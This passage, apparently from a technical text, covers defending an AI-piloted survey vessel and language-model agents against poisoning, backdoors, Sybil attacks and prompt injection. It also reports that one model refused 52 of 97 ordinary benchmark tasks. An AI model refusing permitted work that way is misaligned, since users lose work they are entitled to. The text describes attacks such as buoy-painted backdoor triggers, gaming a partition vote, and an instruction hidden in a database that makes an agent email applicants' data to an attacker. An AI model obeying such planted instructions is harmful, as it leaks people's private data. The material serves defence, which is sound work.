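These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the main backdoor simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data weakened a related backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason for concern about harmful behaviour. Its attack planted fixed malicious commands in models that act as agents, and succeeded more often as model size rose from 0.6 to 4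 billion parameters. That study did not test models of commercial size either.

Partition-and-vote can't give a useful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents if it treats each one as a separate source. The attacker might alter 250 votes, so even a unanimous vote would need at least 500 models to withstand the attack. Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens among 500 models gives each about 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is 500 times smaller than the original and can't replace it.

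The vote might still help in practice. If a developer split the data into 50 parts at random, each part would contain about five of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed. But an attacker who knew the hash function could write documents that land in 26 chosen parts. If each model still needed about 250, then 6,500 documents would control the majority, and a program could write those quickly. This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues didn't test split training.

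### One attacker with many identities

If the developer groups documents by source, keeping each website's pages in a single part, 250 documents from one website can alter only one vote. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, since someone who can place one page can make it longer. With grouping by website, a longer page would still affect only one vote.

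The attacker can respond by using more websites. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many. Someone who publishes through 26 domains could reach 26 of the 50 parts, and expired domains can be cheap, as the attacks on web image collections showed.

Retrieval has the same weakness. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) gave two retrieval systems groups of differently worded passages from one attacker. On average, about four of these passages reached the top ten. RobustRAG's multiple-choice vote would then have six genuine passages and need a lead of more than four among them, so even a 5-to-1 split would not be safe. The benchmark placed the false passages among the candidates for final ranking, so it doesn't show how often they would get that far in a real search.

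Software can't reliably tell from text alone whether reports share a source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that identical reports can come from either one source or several independent ones, and that the two cases can justify different conclusions. In experiments with more than 20,000 language model calls on artificial documents, a method that treated reports as independent became badly overconfident as the number of reports from one source rose from 1 to 32. The share of cases in which its stated range contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. A filter for duplicate reports responded strongly to differences in wording, but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources.

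Provenance records could supply the missing information, letting the developer put all data with the same true origin in one part. This is realistic for the Plymouth team, which could issue the signing keys itself and would know how many people hold one. On the open web, an attacker can create any number of keys and accounts, so signatures help only if somebody limits or checks the identities behind them.

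Even with trustworthy records, the team still has to decide which origin to group by. If it split its recordings by voyage but one labeller worked on every voyage, someone who bribed that labeller could corrupt all the parts. Recordings that share either a voyage or a labeller therefore have to stay together. The team could arrange this by giving each labeller a separate set of voyages. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends varying when and where data is collected and who collects it, which would also create more independent sources to split by.

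### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is that a few bad items can't change the vote, but the vote can still be wrong. If a pattern painted on a buoy fools 45 of 50 cleanly trained models, the vote will be wrong but still certified as one that poisoning a few images couldn't have changed.

The guarantee also fails if the models share anything that an attacker can change. Fifty versions of a Bauza detector trained on separate voyages would still inherit any backdoor in the YOLOv8 file they all start from. Training them from scratch would avoid this but leave each with very little data. Detectors draw boxes around objects instead of choosing one class for an image, so the team would first have to define when two boxes count as a vote for the same ship.

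Finally, the proof assumes that the software assigns the data, trains the models and counts the votes correctly. An intruder can change the result by editing one file in the counting program, however many models vote, so that program belongs in the signed release.

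## Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

Signatures, cross-checks and votes all let some attacks through, so an owner also has to plan for wrong outputs from the model. Containment limits what a system can do, so that a fooled or compromised model causes little harm. Engineers have long used it against intruders who break into computers. But when a model is fooled, nobody has broken in. Every program works as its developers wrote it, and the wrong output travels through the same channels as a right one. Some established practices therefore need changes, and a few don't help at all.

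### Threat modelling for the vessel

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways to attack a system. A team lists its assets, draws how data moves between them and marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from something an attacker may control to something the team relies on. The team then works out which attacks are possible at each boundary and assigns a control to each attack.

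The Bauza's system turns light, radar echoes and radio messages into three pictures, combines them into one image, and shows the resulting detections on the operator's screen. The operator's commands travel back over the radio link to the engine and rudder. A second data flow runs from the recordings, labels and downloaded YOLOv8 file through the training computers to the signed release. The sensors, the download and the radio link are trust boundaries. If the team ever let the detection software steer, there would be another between the detection computer and the rudder, because the detections depend on what strangers put in front of the camera. That boundary is easy to miss because the team owns both sides.

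STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, is a common way to find the attacks. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). The analyst looks for each kind of attack on each element of the diagram. An analyst who considers spoofing of the AIS receiver will readily identify false ships as a threat. The categories fit the camera model less well. Someone who paints a buoy hasn't tampered with any file, and the camera accurately records a real object. A backdoor needs one change to the training images and another to the scene, perhaps years later, so an analyst who works element by element may record two separate threats and dismiss both.

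Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from Intel, propose starting from the assets. They list eight types, including inputs, outputs, data sets, model parameters and the results of monitoring. They also divide confidentiality and integrity into finer grades. An attacker who can write to an asset may be able to do one of the following:

- make arbitrary changes to it;
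- make limited changes, for example to part of it or only changes that nobody will notice;
- influence it indirectly by changing something it depends on;
- contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest.

There are four similar grades of reading, and a ninth capability, withholding the asset from its users. The team first records which capabilities each known vulnerability would give an attacker. It can't inspect the history of downloaded parts, so it writes down what it assumes about them and why, citing provenance records or the producer's reputation. It then lists the minimum capabilities that each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain all of them, even through unrelated vulnerabilities.

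To use a backdoor, an attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs. On the Bauza, a bribed labeller can do the first, and anyone who can attach something to a buoy can do the second, so the attack is in scope. The team can remove either capability or make the wrong output less harmful. The table applies the method to the whole vessel as an illustration.

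| Asset | Trust boundary | Attacker's capability | Attack | Control that limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera input | Sea to camera | Limited changes | Evasion, backdoor trigger | Radar guard on speed and distance |
| AIS input | Radio to receiver | Contribute | Spoofing | Limit on course changes for AIS alone |
| Training labels | Labeller to file store | Limited changes | Poisoning | Radar guard |
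| YOLOv8 file | Website to training computer | Arbitrary changes (assumed) | Malicious code, backdoor | Loading in isolation, radar guard |
| Detections | Detection computer to rudder | Arbitrary changes after a break-in | False or missing ships | Steering limits on a separate computer |
| Operator's commands | Radio link to vessel | Withhold | Jamming | Safe action when the link is lost |

The radar guard, described later in this section, appears in three rows. It works even when no one knows which attack is happening, but an attacker who defeats it removes a control from all three rows.

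STRIDE and the asset-centric method work well together. A radio engineer can use STRIDE to find that an outsider could add AIS messages, then use the list of attack requirements to see which attacks that makes possible. The engineer doesn't need to be an AI specialist. However, the asset-centric method can only match attacks already on the list. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method with a document search system and a coding assistant. These examples show how to apply it, but they are not evidence that it finds more flaws than STRIDE.

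### Permissions, isolation and loading

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. An intruder who takes over one account on a server then cannot reach the rest. For example, a training program needs to read the training data but not change it, so an intruder in that program should not be able to poison the stored recordings.

A fooled model does harm through the permissions it has, so the team has to consider the worst output those permissions allow. If the Bauza's detectors can only mark contacts on a screen, the worst result is a misleading screen, but if they can move the rudder, the worst result is a collision. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software, that let attackers run any Python code through a component for solving maths problems. A calculator that accepted only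 numbers and arithmetic signs would have avoided the risk.

Isolation puts programs in separate compartments, so that an intruder in one can't reach the others. It doesn't stop a fooled model's error, because the wrong output leaves through the permitted channel, but it can still protect whatever checks that output. Isolation has to be set up correctly, and incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 included failures of configuration and isolation around models being tested.

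Safe loading prevents a model file from running code when a program opens it. Pickle files are the best-known danger, but the machine-learning library Keras had a similar one. Its Lambda layers let developers put their own Python functions in a model, and an attacker could use them to hide malicious code. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that blocks this, but Smith and Ingram warn that an attacker can get around it by supplying a file in the older format, which Keras still loads with the old, vulnerable code. An owner who installs every update can therefore still be exposed, so the loading program should also reject old formats.

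Safe loading works as well for AI systems as for other software, but only against malicious code. A backdoor that the model learned in training is stored as ordinary numbers, which a safe file format will load without warning.

### Why a learned weakness can't be patched

Patching still works for the libraries and operating systems around a model. A programmer can find the faulty line, rewrite it and often show that every input that used to trigger the bug is now harmless. But when a model mistakes a painted buoy for a ship, no line of code is responsible for the error. Developers can change what the model has learned only indirectly, through the data and settings they use to train it.

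A toy model shows why this is difficult. Suppose the score for "ship" is *w* · *x*, which multiplies each feature of an image *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results. A painted buoy has the features *x*₁ = (1, 2) and a real boat has *x*₂ = (2, 1). To lower the buoy's score, a training step subtracts 0.2*x*₁ from *w*. The two scores then fall by

buoy: 0.2 × (*x*₁ · *x*₁) = 0.2 × 5 = 1.0,

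boat: 0.2 × (*x*₁ · *x*₂) = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

The repair lowers the real boat's score almost as much as the buoy's. A large network can separate the two better, but different inputs still share weights, so the team has to repeat all its tests after each repair. The repair may also fail on patterns unlike the new training examples. In the Plymouth experiments, adversarial training only partly protected the camera detector against patches.

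While retraining is under way, the team can change how the system uses the model. For example, the system could stop relying on the camera near harbour buoys. For backdoors, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest an alternative to expensive retraining, which is to compare the model's output with a source that doesn't use AI, such as lidar.

### Logging and recovery

Conventional logs record logins, file changes and network connections, so they would show nothing unusual after an evasion attack. To investigate one, the Plymouth team would need the camera images, radar data and AIS messages, along with each detector's scores and the version of the model. Storing all this for a whole voyage may be impractical, but the software could keep the data from the minutes before and after each disagreement between sensors.

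Logs can also give early warning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes safety performance indicators, which measure small violations that may come before a serious one. A self-driving car's developers might count how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The Plymouth team could count how often camera and radar disagree about a nearby contact. A sudden rise could mean a dirty lens, a failing radar or an attack. The team should keep these records confidential, because an attacker could also use them to find where the model is weak.

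Restoring a hacked server from a clean backup removes the intruder's changes, but restoring a fooled model doesn't fix the problem, because it brings back the same weights and the painted buoy is still in the water. An older version probably has the same weakness if the team trained it on the same data. The vessel therefore needs an immediate fallback, such as slowing down and handing control to the operator, while the team works on the model. If the cause was poisoning, provenance records can help the team find the recordings to remove before retraining.

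### Security of the computing platform

These measures depend on the machines underneath them. In 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 033, a specification for computing platforms that run AI in data centres and in edge locations, close to where the data originates. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it includes these requirements:

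- The platform applies least privilege and blocks remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine.
- Secure boot checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system's components.
- Users who share a graphics processor or other AI accelerator can't reach one another's work.
- Models and data stay protected in storage, in transit and during processing.
- The platform keeps AI-related logs securely and can resume training after a failure or attack.
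- It detects attacks on a running model, such as attempts to extract sensitive information.

Most of these requirements would protect the Plymouth team's training computers, and some would help on board. The specification includes decryption tied to particular hardware, which would make it harder for someone who captured the Bauza to copy its models to another machine.

The last requirement is much harder to verify than the others. A tester can alter a start-up file and see whether secure boot stops the machine. No comparable test shows that a platform detects every attack on a model, because attackers can change their queries until the detector misses them. A platform could also meet all the other requirements and work as intended while an attacker fools the model it runs.

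### A simple controller that can override the AI

The Simplex architecture lets a system use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A high-performance controller, here the AI, normally runs the system. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor watches the system's state and gives control to the safe controller when the state gets too close to a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller need not be able to do the AI's job. It only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, so it can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

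The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the Bauza travels at speed *v*, takes *T* seconds to respond, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vT* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 10 knots, or 5.1 metres per second, with *T* = 1 second and an assumed *a* of 0.2 metres per second squared, this gives a stopping distance of 5 + 66 = 71 metres. A ship approaching at the same speed would cover another 137 metres in the 27 seconds that the Bauza takes to stop, so the monitor would have to act when the ships are about 210 metres apart, plus a margin for errors. The other ship could still hit the Bauza after it stops, so the safe controller would also need a rule for turning away. Defining a safe action is harder at sea than on a road, where stopping is more often enough.

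Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the idea on a small rover that drives along a corridor (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network and the camera and had internet access. The other ran the lidar, monitor, safe controller and motors, and had no internet access. The monitor checked the lidar distances every 100 milliseconds. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. After a stop, a person had to give permission before the network could drive again.

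When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, but the safe controller slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision or emergency stop.

This is good evidence that the override works when the network gives bad commands, but only limited evidence about security. The simulated attacker changed one number through a channel the researchers had provided. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a proper cyber-attack. The attacker did not try to break through the hypervisor or feed false distances to the lidar. The researchers also kept the safety zones at the sides small, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops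 in a corridor about two metres wide.

Engineers disagree about how much of a Simplex system they have to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the safe controller, the monitor and the switching rule. The other approach makes no assumptions about the safe controller. Its software keeps calculating a safe path during operation, and the system can return to the latest one at any time. The first approach seems the better fit for a small vessel if its safe actions are few and fixed.

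Designers must also decide whether the AI can regain control. In traditional Simplex, the safe controller keeps control permanently, whereas *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows a switch back and retrains the network while the system is running. If the Bauza could never switch back, an attacker could end its mission with a single false obstacle. But switching back too early could make the vessel alternate between the two controllers, and retraining on data from an attack could poison the model. Requiring the operator's permission, as on the rover, avoids both problems as long as the radio link works.

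### What the monitor can trust

A monitor's reliability depends on the information it receives. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a permitted area. Ordinary navigation equipment can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so engineers can show that the whole system is safe without trusting the AI. This is harder to do for a self-driving car. If the monitor gets its list of nearby objects from the car's own AI perception, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses, so proving the monitor's code correct would not show that the car is safe.

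The monitor can use its own, simpler perception because it doesn't need to know what an object is. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car first detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that treated everything ahead as an obstacle could have ignored the classification. But simple monitors tend to react abruptly and raise false alarms.

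Nuclear power stations reduce this problem with three layers. One system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a thoroughly verified shutdown system acts if both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the middle layer may itself use AI. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare.

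On the Bauza, the equivalent of the shutdown system could be a radar guard that treats any strong echo within the minimum distance as an obstacle. It should read the radar directly, without using the detectors, the combined image or the confidence scores. It would then respond even to a painted boat whose score the cross-checks had reduced to zero. It wouldn't help with a kayak that barely shows on radar. Waves would cause some false alarms, and an attacker could stop the vessel by towing a metal reflector into its path. A forced stop is much better than a collision, except perhaps for a navy whose vessel someone wants to capture.

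### Separating instructions from data

When an assistant built on a language model takes a harmful action, such as sending a file to a stranger, it looks much like a useful one, and a monitor has no physical measurement such as stopping distance to check. But harmful and useful actions can differ in where the instruction came from and whose data they use. Information-flow control tracks both and blocks actions that break a rule.

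CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, applies this to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. Suppose the Bauza's operations centre had such an agent, and somebody asked it to send the harbour master the voyage plan she requested at the last meeting. Her address is in the meeting notes, which an attacker has been able to edit. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

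1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It never reads the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name of the plan. It has no access to tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
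5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

When the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, a cautious labelling rule is

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*), readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

So *z* counts as untrusted if either of its inputs is untrusted, and only someone allowed to read both inputs may read it. A policy could then allow the agent to send *z* to a person *r* only if *r* is in readers(*z*).

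The labels fix a weakness in an earlier design by software developer Simon Willison, which had the two models but no labels. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the altered notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run exactly as planned but send the document to the wrong person. With CaMeL, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user first. Willison particularly likes that the protection doesn't rely on more AI, because an attacker will look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate filter misses.

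CaMeL still allows several kinds of attack. The notes can contain a false date, which the quarantined model will pass on. If the program already contains two alternatives, false data can determine which one runs. The privileged model also relies on its tool descriptions, so an attacker who altered one could probably change the plan itself. Signing the descriptions would make that harder.

Garby and colleagues (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL can also miss a subtler leak, in which information escapes through a branch the program doesn't take. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, the value stays the same and isn't labeled secret, yet anyone who sees it learns that the condition was false. Leaking one such bit is usually tolerable, but a program that tests many secret conditions this way could reveal much more.

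The policies may be the weak point in everyday use. Someone has to write and update them, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. Debenedetti and others acknowledge both problems.

### When agents pass work to one another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it correctly. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. One agent sent messages and another read the applicant database, in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

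The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole text as a trusted request. The model added a step to the program and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can use the result of one tool in their next call, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has some request for which the source can alter a plan.

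Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Data that depends on a tool's output has to be sent as variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't read. The variables keep their labels, so policies can apply across the whole system.

For the tests, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, so that several agents shared the tools. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 attacked runs for each model and setting.

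| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When CaMeL ran in each agent, every successful attack used boundary laundering. Only about nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, but the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit boundary laundering, as an adaptive attacker's would be. The low attack success rates without CaMeL also need careful interpretation. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out an attack. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune to stronger attacks.

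The protection substantially reduces how many tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark with 112 usable tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models. One reason for the drop is that the privileged model has to write its program before any tool output is available. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

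All these tests ran without any data policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating instructions from data. Adding policies would stop more attacks, such as one that replaces an address without changing the plan, but would probably block some legitimate tasks. In separate work, *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify an agent's behaviour before it acts. Such a rule might require the operations centre's agent to get the operator's approval before sending a voyage plan to anyone outside.

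## Standards and control lists that cover the whole system

A control list is a catalogue of security measures that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check one by one. The measures described so far, from signed recordings to a radar guard, come from different fields, and a team that knows one field well can easily leave out measures from another. A list that covers the whole system reduces that risk and gives customers and regulators something they can check without taking the system apart.

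### How a list produces assurance

The process has five steps, whichever list an organisation uses:

1. It chooses a baseline, which is a ready-made selection of controls for systems whose failure would do a similar amount of harm.
2. It tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in details, such as how often to run a check.
3. It implements the controls and keeps records of having done so.
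4. An assessor reads the records, interviews staff and tests some of the controls.
5. The organisation records each control it has not met, the reason, what protects the system instead, and who accepted the remaining risk.

Suppose the list contains a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources. The Plymouth team can apply it to training recordings, which only its own crew should supply, but not to AIS, because avoiding collisions depends on messages from ships the team doesn't know. The team would record an exception, listing the comparison with radar as the substitute and naming the person who accepted the remaining risk.

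A successful assessment shows that the listed controls were in place on that day, as far as the assessor looked. Assessors often look at samples. Suppose the team has 200 batches of labels, two of which lack a valid signature, and the assessor checks 20 batches at random. The chance of missing both is

(180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.81,

so the team would probably pass.

Conformity doesn't measure risk either. A vessel that met 71 of 72 requirements would score almost 99%, but if the missing one was access control on the radio link, an intruder could still make false ships appear on the operator's screen. An assessor who checks controls one at a time may also not notice that several depend on the same component.

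### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, is a European standard for securing AI throughout its life. It began as a voluntary code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out the government's plan to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the current one that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard is not meant for systems that academics build only for research and never deploy, so it would become relevant to the Bauza once somebody relied on the detectors in normal operation.

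The standard divides most of the work among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who put it into use and maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can have several roles, and the University of Plymouth would have all three for the Bauza. The publisher of YOLOv8 would be another developer. The person watching the screen would be an end-user, and the operator would be responsible for giving them guidance on the system's limitations and likely failures.

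The 13 principles contain 72 provisions. In the table, a provision counts as mandatory if it contains "shall" and as recommended if it contains only "should". "Mandatory" means required for anyone who claims to conform, since the standard is not itself a law.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians | 4 | 1 |
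| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
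| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties | Not stated for the principle | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
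| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 49 | 23 |

Many of the mandatory provisions concern things people can write down or set up, such as inventories, access controls, training and incident plans. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. ETSI's separate specification for computing platforms, TS 104 033, adds a bill of materials for models, according to Help Net Security. Anyone who plans to use a released model must repeat its evaluations, so the Plymouth team would have to test YOLOv8 before building on it. If the model were poorly documented, the team would also have to justify its choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the justification with end-users.

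The standard is weaker on checking whether defences work. The principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain only four mandatory provisions and 11 recommendations. Operators must keep logs but need not analyse them. Developers must put every released system through a security assessment, but independent testers and retesting after a major update are optional. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but the standard only recommends that they cover poisoning and other AI-specific attacks.

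One mandatory provision has the opposite problem. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, but it sets no limit on the attacker's strength and no measure of success. Taken literally, this is a requirement that probably no image detector meets. Another provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, was less cautious when ETSI (2026) announced the standard, saying the work meant that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

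An assessor therefore has to decide what "withstand" means. ETSI intends a companion document, TS 104 216, to explain how to evaluate a system against the standard. In January 2026 the British trade association techUK reported that it was still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Without an agreed method, two assessors could apply different tests to the same vessel and reach opposite conclusions.

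A result can also go out of date as soon as someone retrains a model. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change, and has published another specification, TS 104 008, for automated, continuous checks.

### NIST's overlays

Many US organisations already use SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, require contractors to implement it, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. Its writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains.

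NIST plans voluntary overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The most detailed text so far is NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI, prepared for a January workshop. Predictive AI includes classifiers, so this overlay is the closest fit for the Bauza's detectors. The outline's two examples are a system that predicts when machines need maintenance and one that screens job applicants.

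The writers match attacks from NIST's own taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. They then identify the controls an organisation should already have and tailor the selection to each example. They assume the organisation has implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems, so the overlay adds to an existing security programme and can't replace one. The outline works through 11 controls, five from that baseline and six from outside it.

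The work is still unfinished, as control SI-7 on integrity checking shows. In the general version, an organisation must use tools to detect unauthorised changes to [software, firmware and information that it names], and take [actions that it names] when it finds any. The Plymouth team could fill in the first blank with the model files, configuration files and display program. It could fill in the second with refusing to load the altered file and alerting the operator. NIST has proposed SI-7 and an enhancement for automated responses for the overlay, but the outline has no AI-specific text for either.

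It does have such text for RA-5, the control on monitoring and scanning for vulnerabilities.

| Part of RA-5 | General version | Version for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | Frequency or random process chosen by the organisation, and when relevant new vulnerabilities appear | For the organisation's choice: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
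| What to consider | The system and the applications it hosts | Also machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |
| Related attacks | None listed | Targeted poisoning and model poisoning |

The new timing is useful because the team would scan again after retraining a detector. But ordinary scanners look for known software flaws, not backdoors in a model's weights. Listing poisoning beside the control means that the two are related, but not that scanning prevents the attack. Some of the matches also look wrong. For example, the only attack the outline links to its denial-of-service control is one that NIST's taxonomy classes as model theft.

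The outline fills in a blank for only one of the 11 controls, RA-5, and doesn't change the wording of any requirement. The rest of the tailoring is explanation. This makes the overlay easy to add to an existing programme, but an assessor may find little new to test.

NIST proposes another 48 controls and enhancements without AI-specific text. Several correspond to measures in earlier sections, including provenance (SR-4), process isolation (SC-39), fail-safe procedures (SI-17) and differential privacy (SI-19(6)). Surprisingly, NIST's list omits SI-22, information diversity, a control in the general catalogue under which an organisation identifies alternative sources of information and uses them when the main source is corrupted or unavailable. The Bauza does something similar when it compares AIS with radar. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked for suggestions, so later drafts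 may include SI-22.

NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The work appears to be late, because the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft after the January outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026. In that update, NIST also renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change the documents it had already issued.

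Two other NIST documents cover software development and management. SP 800-218A adapts NIST's secure software practices to generative AI and large general-purpose models. It identifies security-critical model artefacts and gives good practices for protecting them. NIST intends to map these practices to SP 800-53 controls in the overlay for developers. The Bauza's small detectors are outside the document's stated scope, but much of its advice on protecting code and model files would still apply.

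The Cyber AI Profile is for people who plan an organisation's whole security programme. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the December 2025 draft, which has tables that give each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. A manager could use these priorities to decide what to fund first, then turn to SP 800-53 for the controls.

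### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is law, unlike the documents above. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider, who is usually the developer, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy, backup plans and fail-safe plans.

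The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- poisoned training data;
- poisoned pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The article gives no test or threshold for an "appropriate" level, and the EU relies on harmonised standards for such detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been preparing one for AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards weren't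 ready.

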